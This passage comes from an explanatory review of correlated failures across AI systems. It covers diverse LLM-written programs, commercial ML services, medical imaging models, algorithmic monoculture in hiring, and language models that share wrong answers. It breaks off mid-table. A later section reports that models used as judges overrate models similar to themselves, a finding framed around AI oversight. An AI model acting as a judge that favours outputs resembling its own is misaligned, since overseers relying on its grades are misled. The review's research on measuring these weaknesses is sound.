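Mixing models, languages or prompts each raised the figure to 44%. In votes of three, all twelve models gained more from adding other models' programs than from adding more of their own. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when the researchers explicitly asked for an unusual solution.

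A mixed vote isn't necessarily the most reliable choice. The strongest pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, but a single GPT-OSS program reached 98%. A vote of five programs from two weak models, Ministral-3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse than one program on average. It would be better to test the best single model first, since adding a less reliable model can lower the vote's reliability more than its different failures raise it.

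The researchers also inspected about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, programs had to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most failed because they relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored its layout.

In another problem, 254 programs repeated an operation once for every unit of a number when a short formula would have worked. They gave correct answers on small inputs but ran out of time on large ones. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

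Brilliant and colleagues had found that different mistakes in the 1986 programs caused failures on the same input. The grid problem shows that one misconception can also cause different failures on different inputs. A second program may then give real protection, even though its author, human or machine, misunderstood the problem in the same way.

### Pairing human and AI programs

Pairing an AI model's program with a human's might protect against failure better than pairing it with another model's. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, using 19,070 human programs and programs by 14 AI models. The human programs were written for three contest problems before AI coding tools became common. The paper's table lists 40,500 usable AI programs, although Campos (2026), in *Revisiting Software Diversity with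 LLMs*, puts the total at 49,500. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed.

Programs written by people and by models often failed on different inputs. One problem gives two numbers and asks for the longest sequence that a certain calculation produces from any starting number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of those by commercial models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so the programmers whose programs failed had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs by smaller models that anyone can download also often failed these tests.

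These inputs were hard for people but not rare, since they made up three-quarters of the test set. They were easy for one group of AI models, which supports Toups and colleagues' point that difficulty depends on who attempts the task.

On a second problem, finding the prime factors of a factorial, the AI programs failed nearly every test, while the human-written programs did much better. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the AI programs didn't match the exact output format the checker expected. If so, the shared failure may have had little to do with the mathematics, and using two AI programs would offer almost no protection against it.

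Like van der Meulen and Revilla, the researchers then removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how pairs would perform as programs improved. On a third problem, determining whether one number divides the factorial of another, they compared pairs at an average failure rate of one in 100,000. A pair of human-written programs failed 212 times less often than a single program, a pair of AI-written programs 119 times less often, and a human–AI pair 407 times less often. On the sequence problem, some human–AI pairs failed less often than they would if their failures were independent.

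This is encouraging for forced diversity, but the most extreme results depend on very few faulty programs. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails any test has a failure rate of at least 1 in 5,000. A group can therefore average 1 failure in 100,000 only if at least 95% of its programs pass every test.

The calculation can also make pairs look more reliable just because the group is large. If only one program in a group of 1,000 ever fails, a randomly drawn pair fails only when both draws pick that program. The pair then fails 1,000 times less often than a single randomly drawn program, whatever the mistake is.

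Almeida and colleagues report that on the prime-factor problem, human pairs reached a 2,093-fold improvement and AI pairs a 1,206-fold improvement. The human group contained 2,091 perfect programs and the AI group 1,205. The reported improvements are higher than these numbers by just two and one, so they appear to be counts of the programs left in each group. They aren't evidence that people made more varied mistakes than the models.

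## Commercial services and dermatology models that fail the same people

People who use a commercial machine-learning service can switch to a competitor if it fails them. Toups and colleagues measured how often switching would help, using an audit in which Chen and colleagues sent the same test items to commercial services each year from 2020 to 2022. The audit compared three services on each of three tasks: Google, Microsoft and IBM recognised spoken commands; Google, Microsoft and Face++ read emotions from photographs of faces; and Google, Amazon and Baidu judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The services may have changed since then, so the failure rates describe only that period.

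### Eleven datasets and two measures of overlap

The table lists the three services' failure rates on each dataset, from best to worst. The expected rate of systemic failure is the product of those three rates.

| Dataset | Failure rates of the three services | All fail, expected | All fail, observed | Observed ÷ expected | Share of the best service's failures that all three share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
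| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | 260 | 53% |
| AMNIST (spoken digits) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | 207 | 13% |
| SHOP (reviews) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 | 50% |
| WAIMAI (reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| YELP (reviews) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.23% | 2.1% | 9 | 49% |
| AFNET (faces) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% | 5.6 | 64% |
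| EXPW (faces) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5.1 | 67% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 | 42% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

Systemic failure was more common on every dataset than it would be if failures were independent. On DIGIT, all three services failed on 12.9% of recordings, about five times the expected rate. On FLUENT, they all failed on only 1%, but that is about 260 times the expected rate.

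When the best service fails a customer, the other two also fail 59% of the time on DIGIT and 53% of the time on FLUENT. These rates are similar, even though FLUENT looks far worse when judged by the ratio.

The ratio misleads because it depends so heavily on how accurate the services are. All three can't fail together more often than the best one fails alone, so the ratio has a ceiling:

highest possible ratio = p₁ / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = 1 / (p₂ × p₃)

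Given the failure rates, the highest possible ratio is about 8 for DIGIT and 494 for FLUENT. Dividing each actual ratio by that maximum again gives 59% for DIGIT and 53% for FLUENT.

AMNIST shows how far apart the two measures can be. It has the second-highest ratio in the table and the lowest share. When the best service failed on an AMNIST recording, at least one competitor was right about 87% of the time. (The observed 0.2% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 17%.)

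The share has a weakness too, because it includes overlap that chance alone would produce. If the services failed independently, the share would be 12% on DIGIT and 0.2% on FLUENT. A customer can use the share to judge how much switching would help, but a high share doesn't by itself mean that the services' failures are related.

Customers of the most accurate service have the least to gain from switching. When that service fails on an item, the chance that both competitors fail rises by about 37 percentage points on average, compared with about 16 points when the least accurate service fails. Much of this gap arises because all the services share the same systemic failures, which make up a larger share of the total for a service that fails less often. On DIGIT, they account for 59% of the most accurate service's failures and 27% of the least accurate service's.

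The number of available systems also matters, because each extra system gives a person another chance. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but systematic exclusion was rare. This is consistent with the results for commercial services, because three failures are enough to exclude someone from a group of three services, and few people have 50 systems to choose from.

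### What happened when one service improved

Toups and colleagues also looked at every case in which a service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the service's earlier mistakes, but only about 10% of those it corrected. These averages imply that a service was about 30% as likely to correct a mistake both competitors shared as one that at least one of them avoided.

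Amazon's error rate on the WAIMAI reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a net reduction of 303 mistakes. The published percentages imply that it corrected about 670 mistakes and made about 370 new ones. The corrections included 78 reviews that all three services had got wrong. But Amazon also started to fail on 78 other reviews that Baidu and Google already got wrong, so the number of systemic failures didn't change.

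| Baidu and Google on the same review | Amazon's mistakes in 2020 | Mistakes it corrected by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 34.1% | 64.7% |
| One right | 29.2% | 23.7% |
| Both wrong | 36.7% | 11.6% |

Amazon was therefore about six times as likely to correct a mistake that neither competitor made as one that both made.

Differences in difficulty also predict this pattern, so it does not necessarily show that the services neglect the customers they all fail. A review that both competitors handle correctly is probably easy, so almost any new version of Amazon's model would have a good chance of getting it right. Likewise, when services got worse, their new mistakes fell disproportionately on items that the others already failed.

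Wrong labels could also contribute. If a dataset records the wrong answer for a review, every service that classifies the review correctly will seem to fail, and improving the services won't fix that.

### Two models and two dermatologists

The dermatology analysis avoids most of the labelling problem because biopsies had established whether each lesion was malignant. Daneshjou and colleagues had collected 656 photographs of lesions and recorded the diagnoses of several AI models and two board-certified dermatologists. Toups and colleagues compared the dermatologists with two of the models, ModelDerm and DeepDerm. They left out a third model because it classified almost every lesion as benign, though including it strengthened the pattern.

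Overall, the two models failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, but the difference varied with skin tone. The rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the independence baseline for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant variation with skin tone.

The three skin-tone groups were small, averaging about 219 images each. In a group of that size, 8.2 points is about 18 images and 1.5 points is about three. The result for light skin could easily be chance.

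A gap measured in percentage points also tends to grow as systems become less accurate, and the models were less accurate on dark skin. Suppose two models' failures have a correlation of 0.3. If each model fails on 20% of images, they fail together 4.8 points more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each fails on 40%, the gap is 7.2 points. This effect may explain part of the disparity, although the dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and their overlap didn't vary in the same way.

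The dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. Both dermatologists were wrong on 155 images, both were right on 356, and only one was right on the remaining 145. If their errors were independent, these counts would imply between 71 and 79 shared failures, so they failed together about twice as often as expected. The other dermatologist was also wrong on at least 68% of the images that the better one got wrong. A patient who distrusts the models' agreement and seeks two human opinions from photographs may therefore gain less than expected.

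The skin-tone result still matters for how regulators check fairness because, as in the hiring example, checking one system at a time can't detect that failures overlap more in one group than in another. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) proves that such differences in correlation can make a market unfair even when every classifier meets a fairness standard. In its experiments, adjusting each classifier to be fairer often made the combined outcome less fair.

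### Brain bleeds and lung nodules

More recent medical comparisons are more informative about hard cases than about under-represented patients. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products for detecting brain bleeds on 3,902 scans from a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists had already read each scan, and the first was usually a trainee. Of the 176 confirmed bleeds, the first radiologist had missed 24.

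The products' miss rate on those 24 bleeds was two to three times their miss rate on all bleeds. If they failed independently of the radiologist, the two rates would be the same.

| Product | Bleeds missed, out of 176 | Expected misses among the radiologist's 24 | Actual misses among the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 9.3 | 18 |
| B | 64 | 8.7 | 21 |
| C (Aidoc) | 17 | 2.3 | 7 |

The actual figures come from the results for each product combined with the radiologist. (A separate table lists three fewer detections for product A, which would make its overlap even greater.) Aidoc missed only 7% of the bleeds the radiologist found but 29% of the 24 the radiologist missed. It was still a useful second reader, since it caught the other 17.

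The true overlap could be larger. Järlevi and colleagues reviewed a scan again only if a radiologist or a product had flagged it, and they counted the other 3,517 scans as negative. A bleed that all five readers missed would therefore count as five correct answers. They report that at least one product detected each of the eight bleeds that both radiologists missed, but their method guaranteed this result because it could not count a bleed that every reader missed.

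*Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* found that two commercial systems for reading lung scans each missed 13–14% of nodules, mostly faint patches known as ground-glass opacities. These misses are serious because persistent patches are malignant up to 34% of the time, compared with 7% for solid nodules. The systems share this weakness but may still miss different nodules. At these failure rates, about 2% of nodules would be missed by both systems if they failed independently, and up to 13% if they failed on the same nodules.

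### Whether difficult items explain the overlap

The reliability researchers treated differences in difficulty as the main reason separate programs fail together. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their baseline because it depends on who is attempting the task, but they ran three checks on how much of the shared failure it might explain.

To test whether ambiguity explained the shared failures, the researchers used the FER+ photographs. Ten people had labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. All three services failed together more often when the annotators disagreed more. But systemic failure exceeded the baseline even on photographs where the annotators fully agreed, so ambiguity to humans explains only part of the overlap.

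The difference between the overlap in failures and the baseline was larger for ambiguous photographs, which people disagreed about more. The ratio of the overlap to the baseline, however, was highest for the photographs people agreed about most.

| | Clear photographs | Ambiguous photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Each service fails | 10% | 50% |
| All three fail, expected | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| All three fail, observed | 3% | 30% |
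| Ratio | 30 | 2.4 |
| Difference | 2.9 points | 17.5 points |

If the two kinds of photograph are equally common, most of the people whom every service fails are in the second column. Someone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that shared failure is mainly a problem with clear photographs.

For the second check, the researchers sorted the skin images by whether the dermatologists got them right. The two models failed together about as often as chance predicts on the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than that on the 155 that both got wrong. This supports difficulty as an explanation, since the dependence disappeared on images that were easy for experts, though the evidence comes from only two dermatologists and two models.

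On the 155 images, the models were also both right more often than expected, which Toups and colleagues found puzzling. With only two systems this is unavoidable:

P(both right) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both fail)

If the failure rates stay the same, any excess of shared failures comes with an equal excess of shared successes.

The third check was a fitted model. It assumes that a fraction α of items is hard and the rest are easy, and that the services fail independently within each group. A service with an overall failure rate of p fails at these rates:

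on hard items: (1 + Δ) × p

on easy items: (1 − αΔ / (1 − α)) × p

Toups and colleagues searched for the values of α and Δ that best matched each dataset. In most of the best fits, 20% to 30% of items were hard, and the hard items were two to five times as hard as average. They considered these values extreme.

If a fifth of the WAIMAI reviews were 4.8 times as hard as average, for example, the three services would fail on 53%, 72% and 87% of those reviews and on less than 1% of the rest. All three would fail together on about 6.7% of reviews, close to the observed 6.5%.

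However, the model can't match every dataset. The search considered only hard groups of at least 10% and values of Δ up to 5. Within those limits, the model can't produce systemic failure above 25 times the baseline, but the observed figure was 43 times on SHOP, 207 times on AMNIST and 260 times on FLUENT. A hard group of about 1% of recordings, which nearly every service gets wrong, would fit FLUENT better. The estimate of 20% to 30% is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated the hardest items are.

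Even a perfect fit wouldn't show why the same items are hard for every service. The recordings could be noisy, or the services could have been trained on similar data.

### The case against a shared algorithm

The main rival explanation is that the systems have something in common. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. People already worried that a shared algorithm could fail everywhere at once in unusual conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can also lower the average quality of decisions in normal conditions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

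In their model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which gives every customer the same list.

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The average value of a hire under the Mallows model, one of the paper's standard ranking models, is as follows.

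| Choice of ranking | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| Only the first firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.230 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.233 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When they share a ranking, the firm that chooses second has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second, whereas a separate ranking would give it an independent assessment of the remaining candidates.

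The loss here is less than 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example where it is about 4%, though they show that the harm could be much greater under other assumptions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms could avoid the loss by sharing an ensemble, which combines many separate algorithms into one ranking. In its simulations, a shared ensemble produced slightly better hires than separate algorithms did, and both beat an ordinary shared algorithm.

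More accurate screening can shut more good candidates out of every firm. Suppose three screening algorithms each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates, independently of one another. If three firms each use a different algorithm, 0.8% of good candidates are rejected by all three. If the firms instead all follow a majority vote of the algorithms, they screen more accurately than any single algorithm would. But the vote still wrongly rejects 10.4% of good candidates, and each of these mistakes is a systemic failure because every firm rejects the same people.

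### Testing the effect of shared data

Hiring models of this kind show what a shared algorithm could do, but they don't measure whether systems with common parts fail on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments to test the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems built from the same data or models will produce more systemic failures.

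To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained models on records of German credit contracts and on responses to a US census survey. Each model predicted something different about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples of the same size from the same source. The researchers repeated this with four kinds of model and averaged each result over 25 runs.

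Models trained on the same people usually produced more systemic failures than models trained on different people, although the models' individual error rates were nearly identical. The difference shrank as the samples grew, and the trends were unstable because so few people were failed by every model.

This design separates difficulty from shared data better than any of the checks on commercial services. The people in the test were the same in both arrangements, so they were equally hard to classify in both, and any reliable increase in systemic failure has to come from the shared sample. That increase is residual dependence, and it arises in the same way as the effect of a shared test suite on two programs.

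*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) divides such failures by their source. Sometimes a training sample is so unrepresentative for a particular input that nearly every model trained on it will fail on that input. At other times the failure depends on chance events during training, and training again may fix it. For example, a fifth of samples might be unrepresentative for an input, with models trained on those samples failing on it 90% of the time and models trained on the others failing 2.5% of the time.

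- One model fails with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2.
- Two models with separate samples both fail with probability 0.2² = 0.04.
- Two models with the same sample both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.025² ≈ 0.16.

Training a second model on the same sample hardly helps in this case. A second sample makes joint failure four times less likely.

Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues compared ways of building two systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some systems started from CLIP, a model already trained on a huge collection of images and captions, while others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. Failures overlapped most among the systems built without CLIP, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

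They suspect that the systems trained from scratch picked up the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader training protected against this. If so, systems built on a shared component can have fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch on the same narrower dataset.

Among the systems that used CLIP, those that left it unchanged and added a simple classifier overlapped more in their failures than those that retrained all of it. The same was true of text systems built on the language model RoBERTa. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as retraining everything, so the proportion of shared parameters is a poor predictor of overlap.

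Toups and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the commercial services because they knew too little about how the companies had built them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which had better information, follows applicants across employers that used screening models from one vendor, pymetrics. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of those companies was automatically rejected by the others that used the same model. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten.

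How surprising this is depends on how selective the positions were. If ten positions each independently rejected 72% of applicants, about 4% of applicants would be rejected from all ten by chance. If each rejected half, only 0.1% would be. Some applicants were also rejected everywhere by different pymetrics models. That could reflect methods the models share or real differences between applicants, since a rejection isn't necessarily a mistake.

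### Whether to correct for difficulty

Toups and colleagues point out that the cause makes no difference to someone whom every service fails, which is a good reason to report systemic failure without any correction. But the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the problem. If the recordings are noisy, a fourth speech service will probably fail too, and a better microphone would help more. If the services were trained on the same narrow set of voices, one trained on other voices might succeed.

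Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined what happens when researchers do correct for difficulty. They used a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the skill of each system and the difficulty of each item from the results:

P(system j gets item i right) = Φ(aᵢ × sⱼ + dᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the system's skill, dᵢ is higher for easier items, aᵢ is how much skill matters for the item, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Two systems show excess dependence if they still tend to be right or wrong together after the researcher subtracts these predictions from their results.

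Language models in two large collections of test results looked strongly dependent in their failures when the baseline treated every item as equally hard. When the baseline accounted for difficulty, most of the excess in shared failures disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This does not settle the dispute in favour of difficulty, because the estimates of difficulty came from the same models. If all the models in a collection share a blind spot, the method classifies the affected items as hard, and difficulty then appears to account for the shared failures.

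In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the other 17 used two different methods. The forests' failures seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed only the forests. As they added the other models, the analysis began to show that the forests failed together more often than expected, because some of the items the forests got wrong were easy for other methods.

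The choice of extra systems can also lead a study to overestimate dependence. In the last step, Jo and colleagues added, as an illustration, 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every item. Such models make the items look more equal in difficulty, so more of the overlap counts as dependence. A careless choice of comparison systems could have a similar effect in a real study.

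They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any shared failure. With three services, each item has one of eight possible patterns of success and failure. If a researcher treats each pattern as its own type of item, every service always succeeds or always fails on a given type, so no dependence remains within that type. The baseline then fits the data perfectly without explaining why the services fail together.

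They advise deciding in advance, from theory, which kinds of variation the baseline may explain, then repeating the analysis with several baselines and a varied set of systems. Where the answers differ, they look for a pattern in what remains unexplained. In the larger of their two collections, with 451 mostly open language models, a more detailed fit separated the models into two clusters. The clusters corresponded better to the models' developers and families than to overall accuracy, and they didn't match differences in subject knowledge. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't account for the overlap in that collection.

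## Language models that give the same wrong answers

A failure matrix shows that two systems failed on the same input, but not what each one answered. Multiple-choice tests of language models also record which wrong option each model picked. This matters because matching wrong answers can win a majority vote and don't set off an alarm that detects disagreement.

### How often two wrong models agree

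In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers from two leaderboards, the AI company Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

The leaderboard analysis covers the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often their wrong answers matched. If a question has k options and each model picks a wrong one at random, they will match with probability 1/(k − 1). Every Helm question has four options, so the chance level is one in three. Most Hugging Face questions have ten, though some have as few as three.

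| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

This measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. Two models that failed together on one question in a thousand would score 100% if they gave the same wrong answer to it. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong options tempting.

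Tempting wrong options don't easily explain the agreement between Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer. Both models failed on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them. The two models may have a common origin, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error.

After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on Helm. They knew the models' base architectures only for Hugging Face, where models with the same one agreed 7.6 points more often. But accuracy mattered even for models that shared neither a developer nor an architecture. The next table gives the agreement that the published regressions predict for two models from different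 developers. "Accurate" and "inaccurate" mean one standard deviation above and below the average model.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 45% | 74% |
| One accurate, one inaccurate | 38% | 58% |
| Both inaccurate | 39% | 52% |

On Helm, agreement climbs steadily with accuracy. On Hugging Face, only the pairs in which both models are accurate stand out.

### Whether accurate models have only the hard questions left

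Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors converge as the models improve. The same trend could appear without convergence, because a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so a larger share of its errors falls on questions that mislead every model.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. On 50 of them, every model, weak or strong, picks the same wrong option 80% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. On the other 950, models fail independently, and when they fail they pick a wrong option at random. A weak model fails on 40% of these 950 questions and a strong one on 5%.

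| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, ordinary questions | 152 | 2 |
| Both wrong, tempting questions | 32 | 32 |
| Same wrong answer, all questions | 83 | 33 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 45% | 95% |

The rate of agreement doubles, although the strong models have no shared weakness that the weak ones lack, and the number of matching wrong answers falls from 83 to 33. A question with the wrong option marked as correct would also raise the rate of agreement, because good models would tend to pick the answer that is really right.

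As a partial check, Kim and colleagues repeat the analysis in an appendix on all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. On Hugging Face, the trend with accuracy disappears: the regression predicts that two models give the same wrong answer on 26% of these questions, whether both are accurate or both are inaccurate. On Helm the trend remains, at 32% for two accurate models and 23% for two inaccurate ones. Neither result is decisive. If models failed independently, this share would drop sharply as they improved, so a constant share could mean that their failures become more dependent, or that nearly all models fail on the same fixed set of questions.

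Jo and colleagues used these same two leaderboards in their reanalysis, which removed most of the excess once it allowed for difficulty. They treated each answer option as a separate item, turning Helm's 14,042 questions into 56,168 items, so their baseline could allow for how tempting each wrong option was as well as how hard the question was. Tempting wrong options and hard questions may therefore account for much of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

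Jo and colleagues say they can't determine, though, whether difficulty explains the overlap among the Helm models or hides blind spots that they all share. The range of models may be too narrow to tell. OpenAI's models, like the random forests in the income experiment, seemed unrelated until the researchers added models from other developers.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a newer method that estimates the chance of a match question by question. Each model answers every question five times. For a given pair, the expected rate of matching is the average of how often all the other models' wrong answers match on each question. If nearly all the models that miss a question pick the same option, one more match there adds little to the score. This corrects for tempting wrong options, provided that the other models don't share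 the pair's blind spot.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are usually right. Two models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions if their errors are independent. An older measure, error consistency, subtracted this expected agreement but counted two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near tie between two options doesn't count as a firm choice.

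observed = the average, over questions, of the sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

expected = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 is the maximum.

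Two hypothetical models each answer 100 four-option questions, put all their probability on one option each time, and get 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10. Their observed agreement is 0.76 and their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.31. It would be 0.42 if all 10 wrong answers matched and 0.13 if none did.

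CAPA doesn't correct for difficulty. Suppose that both models always get the same half of the questions right. On each of the others, each model independently has a 60% chance of being right and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. Their accuracy is again 80%, and CAPA is 0.15 even though their errors on those questions are independent.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both tests. On the larger test, MMLU-Pro, it rose in all 14 subjects. The trend also held when they ignored the probabilities models gave to the answers and used only each model's top answer.

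To check whether difficulty was responsible, they sorted the questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty wasn't a significant factor. But they averaged over all five groups of models at each level, so the check doesn't show whether accurate models are still more alike than inaccurate ones on equally difficult questions. Jo and colleagues also compared their own results with this measure's baseline, and allowing for difficulty reduced the excess there too.

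Training may be part of the explanation, because the trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers train on examples of requests and good replies. Before instruction tuning, Falcon3, a seven-billion-parameter model, had a CAPA of 0.04 with a similar Llama model and 0.02 with a Mistral model. The figures for the tuned versions were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. But some of the increase could come from the measure itself. Two identical models that give each of four options a probability of 25% get a CAPA of zero, so CAPA can rise just because models become more confident.

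### When one model marks another's answers

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and matching mistakes distort the grades. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key. For example, the judge might be right on 80% of questions and the other model on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, the judge accepts 55% + 5% = 60% of the other model's answers, which happens to equal that model's true accuracy. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, as on Helm, the judge accepts 64%.

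The judges in the simulation overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested nine language models as judges of whether written answers were correct, without giving them an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

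### Later results with newer models

The models in both 2025 papers are now old. Several 2026 papers report tests of newer models, and according to most of these papers, choosing a model from another developer does little to avoid shared errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares language models that judge which of two replies is better. On one standard test, the leading companies' models were more accurate than freely downloadable ones, but their errors were more strongly correlated. The correlation averaged 0.42 between judges from different leading companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

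A second test, on the safety of replies, is more informative about the cause. The leading models were almost no more accurate than the downloadable ones on this test, so having only hard cases left to miss shouldn't explain their shared errors. A set of GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared clearly more errors than the downloadable models did, but a set of Gemini models did not (0.32 against 0.29). This is some evidence that a few leading models have more in common than accuracy. However, an "error" here is a departure from a human preference about safety, and models could depart from it together because a different judgment is also reasonable.

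In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, however, Chen (2026) found slightly higher correlations within families than between them. The average was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of fairly easy tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 between on a harder test.

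Unlike the larger comparisons, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that errors were less correlated between its best models than among its weaker ones. Across 62 tasks, the errors of the two best models, one from the Claude family and one from Gemini, were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. The result for the best models comes from a single pair, so it doesn't outweigh the larger comparisons, but it shows that models can be highly accurate without sharing the same errors.

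Asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking several. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of averaging up to 30 estimates of a quantity from the same small model. With the question and the run held fixed, the remaining errors of two answers were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03), consistent with the independence for a given input that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Averaging 30 unbiased answers would have cut the error by 57% to 85%, depending on the model and the test. The median model achieved at most 2.5% of that reduction, because each model's answers to a given question were nearly all wrong in the same direction. Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction.

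### Wrong majorities and total failure

All the correlations so far compare two models at a time. Chen points out that such figures aren't enough to work out how often all the models fail on the same question. The table below shows two possible sets of results for three models on four questions, with a cross for each failure.

| Question | First case: A, B, C | Second case: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
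| 1 | ✗ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✗ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ |
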